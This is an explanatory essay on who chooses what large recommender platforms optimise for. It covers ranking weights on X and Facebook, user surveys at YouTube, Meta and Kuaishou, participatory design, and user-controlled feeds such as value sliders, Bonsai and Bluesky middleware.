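# Involving Communities in Choosing What a Large Platform Optimises For

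## What a platform optimises for, and what participatory design is

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each person sees on a platform, such as posts on X, videos on YouTube, songs on Spotify or products in an online shop. It scores every item and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top. Company staff decide how to calculate the score, and so set the system's objective, which is the quantity a company tells a system or team to maximise.

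The choice of objective matters to many people who have no part in it. *Visibility Allocation Systems* (Ionescu, Forsberg and colleagues, 2025) points out that a default ordering gives a platform considerable influence over what its users see first. Musicians and sellers depend on the same ordering for their audience. Some people are affected without ever using the product. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of driving directions that send traffic through a quiet neighbourhood. Researchers call all these people stakeholders. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), whose authors include staff of Meta, Google and Spotify, lists whether stakeholders could choose the objective, or share in choosing it, among the field's open problems.

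### From predictions to a ranking

A typical recommender works in stages. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough search then narrows possibly billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates, and a slower model scores each of them. Many systems finish by re-ranking the selected items for some further purpose, such as keeping one topic from filling the screen.

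The score is usually a weighted sum. For each candidate, the system predicts how likely this particular user is to respond in various ways, for instance by clicking or commenting. Staff give each kind of response a weight, and the score adds up the results:

score = (weight 1 × predicted response 1) + (weight 2 × predicted response 2) + …

The two halves of this formula differ in kind. Predicting the responses is a forecasting task, which a model can do well or badly. Setting the weights is "a judgment made by the platform", in the words of Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*

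Suppose a platform has two posts to place in someone's feed. For each post, it predicts the chance of a click, the chance of a comment, and the chance that the user would say in a survey that the post was "worth my time".

| | Click | Comment | "Worth my time" | Score with weights 1, 5, 0 | Score with weights 1, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Post B | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 1.43 |

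Under the first set of weights, post A scores 0.30 + (5 × 0.10) = 0.80 and ranks first. Under the second, post B scores 0.20 + 0.03 + (2 × 0.60) = 1.43 and ranks first. The posts, the user and the predictions are the same in both cases. If staff had added the survey answer to the formula but left the comment weight at 5, post B would have overtaken post A only if the survey answer had a weight above 1.125.

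X, formerly Twitter, has recently become the best-documented real case. In the code X released in 2025, all 30 ranking weights were set to a default of zero, and *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) concluded that outsiders could not tell from the code which kinds of behaviour X rewards. European Union law requires platforms to disclose their main ranking parameters in plain language, but not necessarily the numerical weights. X published working values in August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, lists them: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link, −43.2 for pressing "not interested" and −234 for reporting the post.

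The weight on reports multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will report the post, which is on average less than a thousandth of the probability of a like. The average report term therefore subtracts less than half of what the average like term adds. X's developers had to add a correction after some readers took the weights to mean that one report cancels 468 likes.

A big change in a weight also doesn't guarantee a big change in the feed. Platforms adjust their weights frequently, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* X cut its reply weight from 13.5 in 2023 to 5 in 2026. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 system from its published code, ran it on posts about the 2024 US election, and then put in the new weights. The order of the posts barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.995 between old and new, where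 1 means an identical order. This was a simulation on one political topic, but it suggests that bargaining hard over a single weight may achieve little. The order does flip in the invented example, because the two posts differ sharply on a response that previously had no weight.

Adding the predictions together is also a choice. In a sum, enough predicted likes can make up for a lack of predicted replies. A platform could instead hold a post back until its predicted replies and quotations reach some minimum, as Li and Gao recommend for slowing the spread of posts from unreliable sources. If communities could choose only the weights, engineers would still decide how to combine the predictions.

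Clicks, comments, shares and time spent are together called engagement. Companies use engagement because it is plentiful and they expect it to track something of value to the user or the business. It is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. It is an imperfect proxy partly because large volumes of behavioural data over-represent fast, emotional reactions, according to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026). Surveys can collect more considered opinions, but they reach only a very small fraction of users. Companies therefore train a model on the survey answers to predict what everyone else would have said. The "worth my time" column in the table is such a prediction, so it is also a proxy, and staff have to keep checking it against real answers.

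### Where the objective enters

Staff build objectives into a system at several points before it orders a feed. A company gives a team a metric to raise, and the team chooses its projects to raise it. Engineers train models to predict particular responses, and the ranking can give weight only to responses that a model predicts. Teams try out changes in A/B tests, in which a random group of users gets the new version while others keep the old one, and managers favour changes that improve the metrics they watch. Platforms typically choose the weights through A/B tests too, according to *CTRL-Rec* (2025).

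In their 2022 paper, Stray and colleagues describe how a company might change its news recommender to show more political diversity. Staff first have to decide what diversity means. They might ask paid raters, "Does this set of articles include constructive contributions from multiple perspectives?", and train a model to predict the answers. They then add the model's output to the ranking and test the new version on a small group of users. If diversity rises but engagement falls, teams negotiate over whether the gain is worth the loss. If the company keeps the change, staff may set a guardrail, which limits how much any later change may reduce diversity. The example is a composite drawn from the authors' experience, and they say that companies publish little about how they do this work. It is therefore better evidence of which decisions have to be made than of how any particular company makes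 them.

The guardrail matters because a community could get diversity weighted in the final ordering, then lose the benefit a few months later when a team with a target for time spent launches a change that undoes it. Influence at one of these points may achieve little without influence at the others.

### How staff change an objective

Platforms change their objectives in response to complaints. Stray and colleagues (2021) found a common three-step practice in published cases. Staff identify a concept, operationalise it (choose a concrete procedure for detecting it), and adjust the system so that users see more or less of it.

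Clickbait is an example of this sequence. Early recommenders often ranked items by how likely a user was to click them, which favoured items with attention-grabbing titles. Designers noticed the problem and defined it. They first tried simple measures, such as how long a reader stayed on a page before returning to the list, and later trained classifiers on hand-labelled examples, which worked better. They could then reduce clickbait by making its reduction one of a model's training objectives, by favouring changes that reduced it when deciding what to launch, or by moving or removing individual items when serving recommendations.

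Stray and colleagues grant that this has worked for a variety of issues, but object that it is reactive. Staff take up problems one at a time, often after they have become widespread, and fixing one problem can cause another. For example, moving from clicks to time spent may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Each round of research, labelling and training takes "months if not years", which they think is hopeless for billions of people in millions of communities. Because the process starts when a designer notices a problem, it favours problems that designers and their friends have, as well as the designers' own moral views. Stray and colleagues infer this bias from how the process works. They did not count the problems that companies missed, which would be hard for anyone to do.

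The complaint about speed is probably out of date. X's 2025 code includes a layer in which Grok, the company's language model, can label posts as "slop" or "low quality", and labelling with a general-purpose model should take much less preparation than building a dedicated classifier. But Bekavac and Mayer found no definition of either label in the release. Speeding up the second step doesn't change who takes the first, and here it has made the company's definitions harder to inspect.

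### Participatory design

In participatory design, the people a system affects help to design it and share in the decisions, instead of only being studied. It began in the Scandinavian movement for workplace democracy. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the early projects aimed to strengthen trade unions so that workers could influence their conditions and the technology they worked with. Later projects moved away from the unions and into ordinary software development for organisations. Workshops became the usual setting, where participants and researchers work with stories, mock-ups and rough prototypes. Ekstrand and colleagues still describe participatory design as a political stance as well as a method.

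They contrast this with how recommenders are usually developed. Designers spot an opportunity, try out ideas on stored data, perhaps show an early version to a few users, and run an online test. Users mainly evaluate the designers' ideas, and in an A/B test they do so through their clicks.

Ekstrand and colleagues use a four-level scale to describe how far people take part in design. In consultation, designers informally ask people for opinions or preferences. In involvement, people get a more substantial chance to contribute to decisions. In participation, people guide the design process and may even set its agenda. In co-production, they have an equal say over the project's goals and outcomes. Many writers use "co-design" and "participatory design" interchangeably, but co-design typically reaches the level of participation, while participatory design in its full sense aims at co-production.

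In the example of the two invented posts, a company that asks a focus group whether comments are a sign of a good post is consulting. Users are involved if they help write the "worth my time" question and comment on drafts of the formula. They participate, in the scale's sense, if they steer the work, for example by insisting that the project deal with arguments in the comments first. In co-production, users and staff would jointly settle the weights of 1, 1 and 2 and later judge whether the new feed was better.

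By this measure, much of what companies and researchers call participation ranks low. Ekstrand and colleagues relay the criticism that recent co-design of AI systems has often amounted to a single workshop or focus group, held to get feedback on things the designers had already made. X's offer of August 2026 does not rank much higher, because anyone may propose a code change but X's engineers decide what to accept. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that the engineers would consider changes from outsiders, and he liked the idea of an algorithm "by the public" (quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*).

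The first of two reasons to want more than this is instrumental. People know their own needs, so a design process that includes them should produce a better system. Ekstrand and colleagues say that stakeholders are best placed to express what they need. The residents of the calm neighbourhood are an example, since they generate no clicks for the map company to learn from. But many people say they watch more television than they would endorse on reflection, so what people ask for may depend on when they are asked. People also can't see some effects from their own experience. For example, nobody can tell from their own recommendations whether a music service treats its artists fairly, because that shows up only in statistics across many users.

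The other reason is political: people have a claim to a say in decisions that shape their lives, whether or not their say improves the result. Ekstrand and colleagues borrow a distinction between "power to" and "power over". A user who adjusts the settings in an app has power to act within a system that others designed, while participatory design is meant to share power over the design itself.

If a company could predict perfectly which objective its users would choose, the instrumental case for asking them would largely disappear, but the political case would be just as strong. Similarly, Stray and colleagues argued in 2022 that two metrics that track an outcome equally well may still not be interchangeable, because stakeholders have to accept the way someone arrived at them. The two cases also call for different evidence. A trial that finds users no happier with a jointly designed feed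 counts against the instrumental case but has almost no bearing on the political one.

People who weigh these reasons differently disagree about who should set a large platform's objective. Some would leave the choice with the company and have it survey its users, as Facebook and YouTube have done when revising what their feeds optimise for. Others would have each user choose only for their own feed. Advocates of participatory design want users, creators and other stakeholders to work out the objective with the engineers, as drivers, donors and recipients did for a food-donation service. Advocates of platform assemblies would pick a random sample of users or citizens and give them information and time to deliberate on everyone's behalf. Sceptics reply that none of this changes much while the company still decides what to ask and whether to act on the answer.

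## The company chooses, guided by user surveys

Somebody has to specify an objective. Stray and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a rule against promoting false news doesn't determine what a news recommender should select instead. The best argument for leaving this job to the company is that its staff can try a new objective in an A/B test, see what it does, and drop it if the results are bad. A workshop of users or a panel of citizens would need the company to run the test for them.

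Long experiments have revealed effects that were hard to predict. Facebook once removed some of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, which mostly meant lifting penalties on clickbait and "ad farms". After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active overall. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected this and similar cases in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, after a workshop with staff from seven platforms. They also report that the experiments used to decide on a launch typically run for one or two weeks. Managers would therefore have to wait much longer than they usually do to get the full benefit of their company's data.

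Surveys are meant to capture what users' behaviour doesn't show. Someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys may care about the awards, the singer or her dress, and the company can't tell which from the like. Likes also come disproportionately from a small group of very active users, whereas a company can survey people at random. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that when Facebook's earlier rules of thumb identified a video as matching a user's interests, the user agreed only 48.3% of the time, which suggests a wide gap between behaviour and opinion. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using surveys about individual items in their rankings.

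### How a survey becomes an objective

Very few users answer these surveys. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, shows its questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views, and that users click on fewer than 2% of the questionnaires. The company therefore gets less than one answer per 10,000 views, but it has to rank videos for all of them.

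Staff begin by asking users about a particular item just after they have seen it. Facebook asks some viewers of Reels, its short videos, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offers "uncertain" as a third answer, so that people without a view don't have to invent one. It waits until the user has watched seven seconds or half the video, so that they have seen enough to judge, but this leaves out anyone who disliked the video enough to swipe it away at once. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a later survey in which Meta researchers avoided that problem by asking about skipped videos too. They then gave extra weight to answers from the kinds of people who tend to ignore surveys.

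To predict the missing answers, Meta reduces the five-point answers to two categories and trains a small model on them. Its inputs include predictions that the main ranking system already makes about the user's behaviour. The model estimates the probability that the user would say the video matches their interests. Meta reports that the model is right 71.5% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the old rules.

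This is an improvement, but the model still gets more than a quarter of the answers wrong. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they account for only around 4% of the variation in those answers. A weak prediction can still improve a ranking on average when the system uses it billions of times. But because few users have answered enough surveys to move their own feed, the survey term for any one person mostly reflects what people with similar behaviour said.

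Engineers can then add the prediction to the score with an ordinary weight, as in the earlier "worth my time" example. Bakhshi and colleagues describe a more cautious method, which ignores the prediction unless the model is fairly sure:

final score = usual score + boost − demotion

A video gets a fixed boost if the predicted probability of a favourable answer is above 0.76. If the probability is below 0.38, the video loses points in proportion to the shortfall. Anything in between keeps its usual score. Suppose, for illustration, that the boost is 0.10 and the demotion is half the shortfall. A video at 0.80 gains 0.10, a video at 0.60 is unaffected, and a video at 0.18 loses 0.5 × (0.38 − 0.18) = 0.10. Staff set the size of the boost and the demotion, and so decide how much weight users' answers get relative to the rest of the score.

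Finally, staff keep checking the model's predictions against fresh survey answers. YouTube explained in a 2021 post that it holds some responses back from training for this check. Companies also run A/B tests of the new ranking as a whole. In Meta's test, which involved over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. In Kuaishou's seven-day test in two parts of its service, satisfaction rose by 0.9% in one and 0.5% in the other, and watch time rose by about half a percent in both.

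These results are weak evidence that satisfying people always increases engagement, because both companies were describing systems they had decided to keep. A survey term that made users happier but reduced watch time would be less likely to pass testing, and less likely to appear in an engineering blog.

### YouTube accepts a loss and recovers it

YouTube did accept such losses, at least for a while. In 2012 it began to rank by watch time as well as clicks, and views immediately fell by 20%. Cristos Goodrow, who had argued for the change inside the company, reasoned that viewers were happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video. He later conceded that watch time is also flawed, because people stay up late watching things they regret.

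Around 2015, YouTube added satisfaction surveys that ask users to rate a video from one to five stars and explain very high or low ratings. YouTube counts time spent on a video as "valued watchtime" only if the user gives the video four or five stars.

Around the same time, YouTube stopped recommending tabloid-style videos, including one called "World's Worst Parents" with a thumbnail of a baby in a pot on a stove. According to Goodrow's account, reproduced in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020), watch time was down by half a percent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than before. The 2021 post gives the eventual gain as 0.5% over two and a half months, relative to setting no limits.

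This is the most encouraging case for company control, since a manager who looked only at the first three weeks might have reversed the decision. It is less clear that surveys led to the decision, since Goodrow describes the demotion as a policy that staff adopted because they thought it better for viewers. The figures also come from the company, which hasn't published the experiment behind them.

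YouTube doesn't optimise for viewer satisfaction alone. Goodrow observes that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but that YouTube still doesn't want to recommend it. For news and scientific topics, outside evaluators rate the quality of the information using the company's guidelines, and their ratings can override both clicks and survey answers. A reasonable argument for this is that a satisfied viewer can't speak for other people whom misinformation harms. But it means surveys inform the objective only within limits the company sets.

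The Mozilla Foundation disputes that YouTube has put satisfaction ahead of engagement. The dispute is hard to settle partly because YouTube uses "satisfaction" broadly. In a 2019 technical paper that Stray quotes, YouTube's engineers list liking a video among their "satisfaction objectives", so the category includes ordinary behaviour as well as survey answers. Outsiders would need to know the weight the system gives each signal to tell how much the surveys count, and YouTube says that its system has no set formula.

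### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

Facebook's 2018 change is the best-documented attempt by a platform to replace its objective with something closer to well-being. That January, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that product teams would aim for "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) instead of helping people find relevant content. He cited research suggesting that interacting with friends is better for people than passively watching videos, and he expected time spent on Facebook to fall.

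Facebook had already changed its video recommendations in the last quarter of 2017, and Zuckerberg told investors that this and other quality changes had cut time spent on the platform by roughly 5%, or 50 million hours a day, according to Fox Business' *Facebook Inc. (FB) Q4 2017 Earnings Conference Call Transcript*. People often attribute this drop to MSI, but it happened before Facebook adopted that metric. It is still evidence that a company will sometimes give up a large amount of engagement.

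Facebook told investors that it measured meaningful interactions by asking a panel of thousands of people about the most meaningful content they had seen on or off the platform. More details became public in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former product manager, released internal documents. The company had also worried that people were posting, commenting and sharing less. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* reports that staff put the first version of the metric together in just over a month and surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive.

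The resulting formula gave a like 1 point. An emoji reaction, or a reshare without any added text, got 5 points. A comment, message or reshare got 30 points if Facebook judged it "significant", which required roughly five or more different words or, in some cases, a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the total by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment from a stranger, whether friendly or not, was therefore worth 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, nine times as much as an undiscounted like.

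The survey answers helped staff adjust this formula's multipliers, because people said that who interacted with them mattered more than how. But many said they placed little value on having their posts reshared, and reshares still received between 5 and 30 points. Staff also drew on experiments that had given some posts extra likes or comments, using the results to predict how many more posts people would write in response. The points therefore combined what users said they valued with what would get them to post more, and nobody outside the company could have separated the two.

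By the company's usual measures, MSI worked. The decline in comments slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. (Hagey and Horwitz's 2021 article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* reports that time spent fell as expected, while Metz cites a 2019 note that lists time in the News Feed among the gains.) But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many said their feeds had got worse.

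The problem was that arguments produce comments. That autumn, Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while his company's other material struggled. He cited a post about things white people say, which had drawn 16,000 comments, many attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Publishers and parties had an interest in blaming the algorithm for what they chose to post, but Facebook's researchers found support for the complaint in their own data. In November 2018 they looked at links from BuzzFeed and 13 other publishers and found that posts with more negative comments got more clicks. A separate 2019 report, which Nieman Lab (2021) summarised, found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion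 and guns.

The angry-face reaction is a clear example of a poorly chosen weight. From 2017, Facebook counted each emoji reaction as five likes, on the theory that choosing one took more effort and showed stronger feeling. Zuckerberg encouraged users to press "angry" to signal dislike, although doing so made Facebook show similar posts more often. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that the company's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

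Angry reactions were rare, at 429 million a week compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, they would have added only about 3% as many points as likes did. The weight still mattered because angry reactions clustered on particular posts.

Facebook cut the weight to 4 in 2018, to 1.5 in 2020 and to zero that September. Its data scientists then found that users were getting less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. So the company could probably have made the change much earlier without losing much activity. Staff had proposed lower weights for some reactions in 2019, but managers turned down a worldwide version at the last minute.

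Facebook's record qualifies the claim that companies can change course quickly. In April 2018, Facebook noticed that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day. By the end of September, it was using a different mix of MSI and video in 11 countries. Dealing with the angry reaction took about three years from the first internal warnings. The company knew about both problems but responded much faster to the one that affected growth.

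Facebook's handling of reshares suggests why. Staff proposed to stop boosting posts likely to be reshared in long chains, and tests on political and health posts showed that this reduced false content. Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed extending it. She wrote in a memo, quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, that Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI (meaningful social interactions) was Facebook's proxy for well-being, but protecting it had become a reason to reject changes that might have improved well-being.

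Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice-president of engineering, replied that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent, and that the company had a team to limit the damage. People will also exploit objectives chosen by communities to some extent. A jointly designed formula that rewarded comments would have rewarded angry comments just as much, and its designers would have needed someone to notice this.

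### What happens when the answers are expensive

Facebook kept adding surveys after 2018. In 2019 it asked people to list their closest friends and to say which links were worth their time, and trained models on the answers (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal*, 2019). Internally, it tried a more ambitious question, asking users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". This partly met Stray's objection that platforms were optimising for each person's satisfaction and neglecting effects on communities.

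*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that surveyed users were more likely to call a post "bad for the world" if it had reached many people. Staff trained a model to predict that answer and moved such posts down the feed. In early tests this reduced the visibility of objectionable content, but people also opened Facebook less often. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce usage, and the company approved it. A Facebook spokesman told the reporters that the company never makes a News Feed change solely because of its effect on time spent, but the team's own summary gave the drop in usage as the reason for trying a different approach.

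In 2020, Facebook users gave a fairly clear opinion in surveys, and a model turned it into a working objective. But the company decided how strongly to apply that objective, and it chose a level that caused it no measurable loss.

Bakhshi and colleagues at Meta recently applied a similar test one step earlier, when staff choose the survey question. They compared three questions in 18 countries, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. The questions asked whether a video was worth the user's time, whether it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The researchers then checked whether the answers helped predict if the user would come back the next day.

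| Information used | Accuracy in predicting next-day return |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% |
| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% |
| Plus "match your interests" | 78.2% |
| Plus "likely to return" | 83.0% |

They chose the question about returning and built it into the ranking. In a 14-day test, reports of bad content fell by about 1.4% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%, so users seem to have benefited. Visits per user rose by 0.03%, which was barely distinguishable from zero.

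The flat result for "worth your time" suggests that people's judgement of whether a video was worth their time doesn't predict whether they will come back. If so, a company that wants them to come back has no commercial reason to act on that judgement. This was one test over a single day, and dissatisfaction may drive people away more slowly than that. Still, the result weakens the hope that a company's interests will lead it to the objective its users would choose.

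Users had little part in choosing between the three. The researchers interviewed eight people in the United States to make sure they understood the new question. These interviews count as consultation at most on Ekstrand and colleagues' scale, and they concerned the wording of a question whose purpose the company had already decided.

The platforms' public descriptions of their objectives are much broader. *Recommendations*, YouTube's current explanation, says the aim is to help people find videos "they want to watch and that will give them value", and lists satisfaction surveys as one source of feedback. In 2025 a YouTube employee, Beaupré, said that the company wants to know how viewers feel as well as what they do, according to Search Engine Journal. Meta says that its surveys help Facebook Reels to show content that people "genuinely care about", and reports better retention as a main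 result. Users cannot learn from these statements what either company would do when value and retention conflict.

### Consultation that nobody could see

Stray gave Facebook and YouTube some credit for adopting measures related to well-being and for accepting lower engagement, at least temporarily. His main criticism was that there was no record of either company consulting the people who were supposed to benefit, and no public evaluation of the results. He called this "algorithmic management", as opposed to governance.

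The best reply is that Facebook did consult people and evaluate the results, though Stray couldn't have known this in 2020. It surveyed 69,000 people before the launch, far more than any participatory design project could gather in a room. It tested three versions of the scale on users first. Afterwards it ran further user surveys, and *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists two of them among the company's internal documents. A defender could add that companies now publish more. The recent papers from Meta and Kuaishou give their survey questions, methods and test results, which nobody outside the companies could have found in 2018.

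This reply answers the literal charge better than the underlying one. The 69,000 people told Facebook which kinds of feedback they valued, but Facebook didn't ask them whether comments should count thirty times as much as likes, or whether it should pursue more interaction at all. It had earlier let users vote on some of its policies, and in 2018 it used a two-question survey to rate news outlets, but it never put the MSI formula to users in either way. Jenna Burrell, research director at the non-profit Data & Society, told Metz that the research looked quite limited because it apparently didn't cover the content of people's posts and comments; this omission is closely related to what went wrong.

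Users told Facebook in the summer of 2018 that their feeds were worse, but the public only learned of it three years later, from a whistleblower. The company had the information but lacked pressure to act on it. If it had published the results at the time, publishers, researchers and users could have pressed for the changes that staff were proposing internally.

Even if companies disclosed everything, some outcomes would remain unknown. The test results they now publish cover engagement, retention and ratings of single videos. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking changes can alter how often people report experiences such as harassment, but seldom shift well-being or polarisation enough for a typical experiment to detect. Outside researchers have run their own experiments to look for such effects. A product team choosing between two objectives will usually have precise figures for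 visits and watch time, but no comparable measure of whether people are better off.

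## Each user chooses for themselves

If a company can't measure whether people are better off, it could let each user judge their own feed. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why one setting may never suit everyone. Some people want to avoid unreliable posts entirely, while others want to know what misinformation their friends and relatives are seeing so they can talk to them about it. Separate feeds can satisfy both groups, which a platform-wide penalty on misinformation can't do.

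If users control only their own feeds, nobody is outvoted. Nobody has to write a question that makes sense to a billion people, or find a fair way to combine the answers. In principle, a user's choice also takes effect without a manager first checking what it does to engagement.

The simplest mechanism lets users choose among ready-made rankings, such as the company's own and a feed of the newest posts from accounts they follow. European Union law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Researchers have also built sliders that set how much different values count, and tools that turn a written description into a feed. On some platforms, users can adopt feeds that other people have made.

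### Sliders over values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested sliders on people's own X feeds. They took their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory arranges 19 basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring and equality, tend to go together, while those on opposite sides, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, uses each post's text, images and links to score how strongly the post supports each value, from 0 to 6. A post that contradicts a value gets 0, the same as a post unrelated to it. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. The system then ranks posts by the weighted sum of their value scores, whereas platforms use a weighted sum of predicted responses.

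Suppose someone gives caring a weight of 1, wealth a weight of −0.5 and everything else 0. A post about a neighbour's fundraiser that scores 5 for caring and 2 for wealth gets 5 − 1 = 4. A post showing off a new car that scores 0 for caring and 6 for wealth gets −3, so it ranks lower.

In the first experiment, 141 X users in the United States filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then saw pairs of unlabelled feeds made from their own posts, one in X's order and one ranked by a single value they held strongly. They correctly identified which feed contained more of that value 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right about 90% of the time when the value was caring, but did no better than chance when it was avoiding upsetting other people.

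In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves and then tried to pick out the feed they had designed. Those who moved one slider succeeded 72.6% of the time, and those who moved more than one succeeded 61.5% of the time. Assuming that people guessed when they couldn't tell, participants recognised their feed in about 45% of trials with one slider and 23% with several. Moving still more sliders made little further difference. Some people complained of too many options, while others resented the limit on how many sliders they could move.

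Among the 47 people who could use all 19 sliders, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found almost no relation between the order of the new feeds and X's order, with a rank correlation of 0.06. This is not enough evidence for the researchers' conclusion that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. Ranking posts by almost any new criterion would scramble the order, and the experiment tested whether people could recognise their feeds, not whether they preferred them. The direction of the changes is more informative. X's own ranking gave most prominence to pleasure and novelty, whereas the users' settings most increased the prominence of the group of values that includes caring, equality and tolerance.

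*Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) offered people many more options through a browser extension that re-ranks X using 78 values from six published lists, including Stray and colleagues' 2022 list for recommender systems. In a ten-minute trial, 44 people with access to all 78 values used about half of them on average. Most values were used by fewer than half of the participants, but even the least popular was used by nearly a third. This supports the claim that people differ, although the interface encouraged exploration by suggesting values to try.

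The menu also affected what people seemed to want. The average weight for "equality" was 0.50 among people who saw only a short list containing it, and 0.07 among those with the full library. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that people with more options chose more precise values, such as tolerance. That is plausible, but it means that whoever writes the menu has some influence over the result. The researchers also left out "diversity of content" because nobody can judge it from a single post, so users who want a more varied feed have no slider for it.

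### Describing a feed in words

In 2020, Stray anticipated the difficulty with sliders. He argued that any set of controls has to be small enough for people to manage, which makes it hard to express a nuanced idea of well-being. He thought controls in ordinary language might help.

*Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for Bluesky, a social network similar to X. A user might ask for research on quantum computing and European politics, without posts designed to provoke outrage. A language model suggests accounts and searches to use as sources, and turns the request into rules that the user can edit. It then scores each post from 0 to 10 against the rules and removes those that score 0. The system ranks the remaining posts by relevance, recency and popularity, using one of four presets that the user picks.

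The researchers defined popularity as likes plus twice the replies plus three times the reposts, so even a feed that users write for themselves can contain weights that somebody else chose.

Fifteen people used Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. One was pleased to see researchers' work without their political posts. Another liked being able to "like" a post without worrying about how it would change the feed. This is an advantage over engagement ranking, where a like meant as a message to a friend also counts as a request for more similar posts.

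The effort of building a feed was a problem for many of the 15 participants. Four kept refining their feeds and thought it was worthwhile. Five made minimal changes and then decided that more work wouldn't be worthwhile. The other six found their first feed inadequate and either stopped using it or built a different one. All but one of the participants were academics, and all had volunteered to try a feed-building tool, so most people would probably put in less work.

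Better language models would fix some of the disappointments. Bonsai used GPT-4o, which newer models have long surpassed, and it lacked data for some requests, such as finding people nearby. But some participants struggled to say what they wanted. One couldn't describe their sense of humour. Another wanted fewer posts about a conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to put this in writing when other people had to live through it.

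### What platforms offer and how many people use it

Large platforms began offering simpler versions of these controls in 2025 and 2026. Instagram launched "Your Algorithm" for its short videos in December 2025 and had extended it to the main feed by June 2026, according to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025). Users see an AI-generated summary of their interests and can ask for more or less of any topic. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* reports that the recommendations changed surprisingly quickly, but that users can't ask for fewer advertisements. TikTok has a similar tool called Manage Topics, according to Search Engine Land.

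On Threads, Meta's text-based network, users can write a public post beginning "Dear Algo" to say what they want to see. The request lasts three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* notes that Meta didn't disclose how much weight a request gets against other signals. Meta's *User Control*, updated in March 2026, also lists chronological feeds, a setting for political content and custom feeds on Threads.

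These are mostly controls over topics and sources. An Instagram user can ask for more running and less football, but can't tell the system to value a thoughtful reply more than a quick like. The company still chooses the objective used to rank the running videos.

Neither Instagram nor Meta says in its announcement how many people use the new controls. When Instagram extended its tool to English speakers worldwide, Social Media Today treated take-up as an open question.

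Bluesky provides better evidence, because its data are public and anyone can publish a feed for others to use. Researchers call such third-party services "middleware". Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, found about 33 million accounts and 88,302 custom feeds in January 2026. Roughly one account in 800 had created a feed. The feeds had 1.32 million likes in total, so at most 4% of accounts had liked one. Among feeds with any likes, the median had three, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000.

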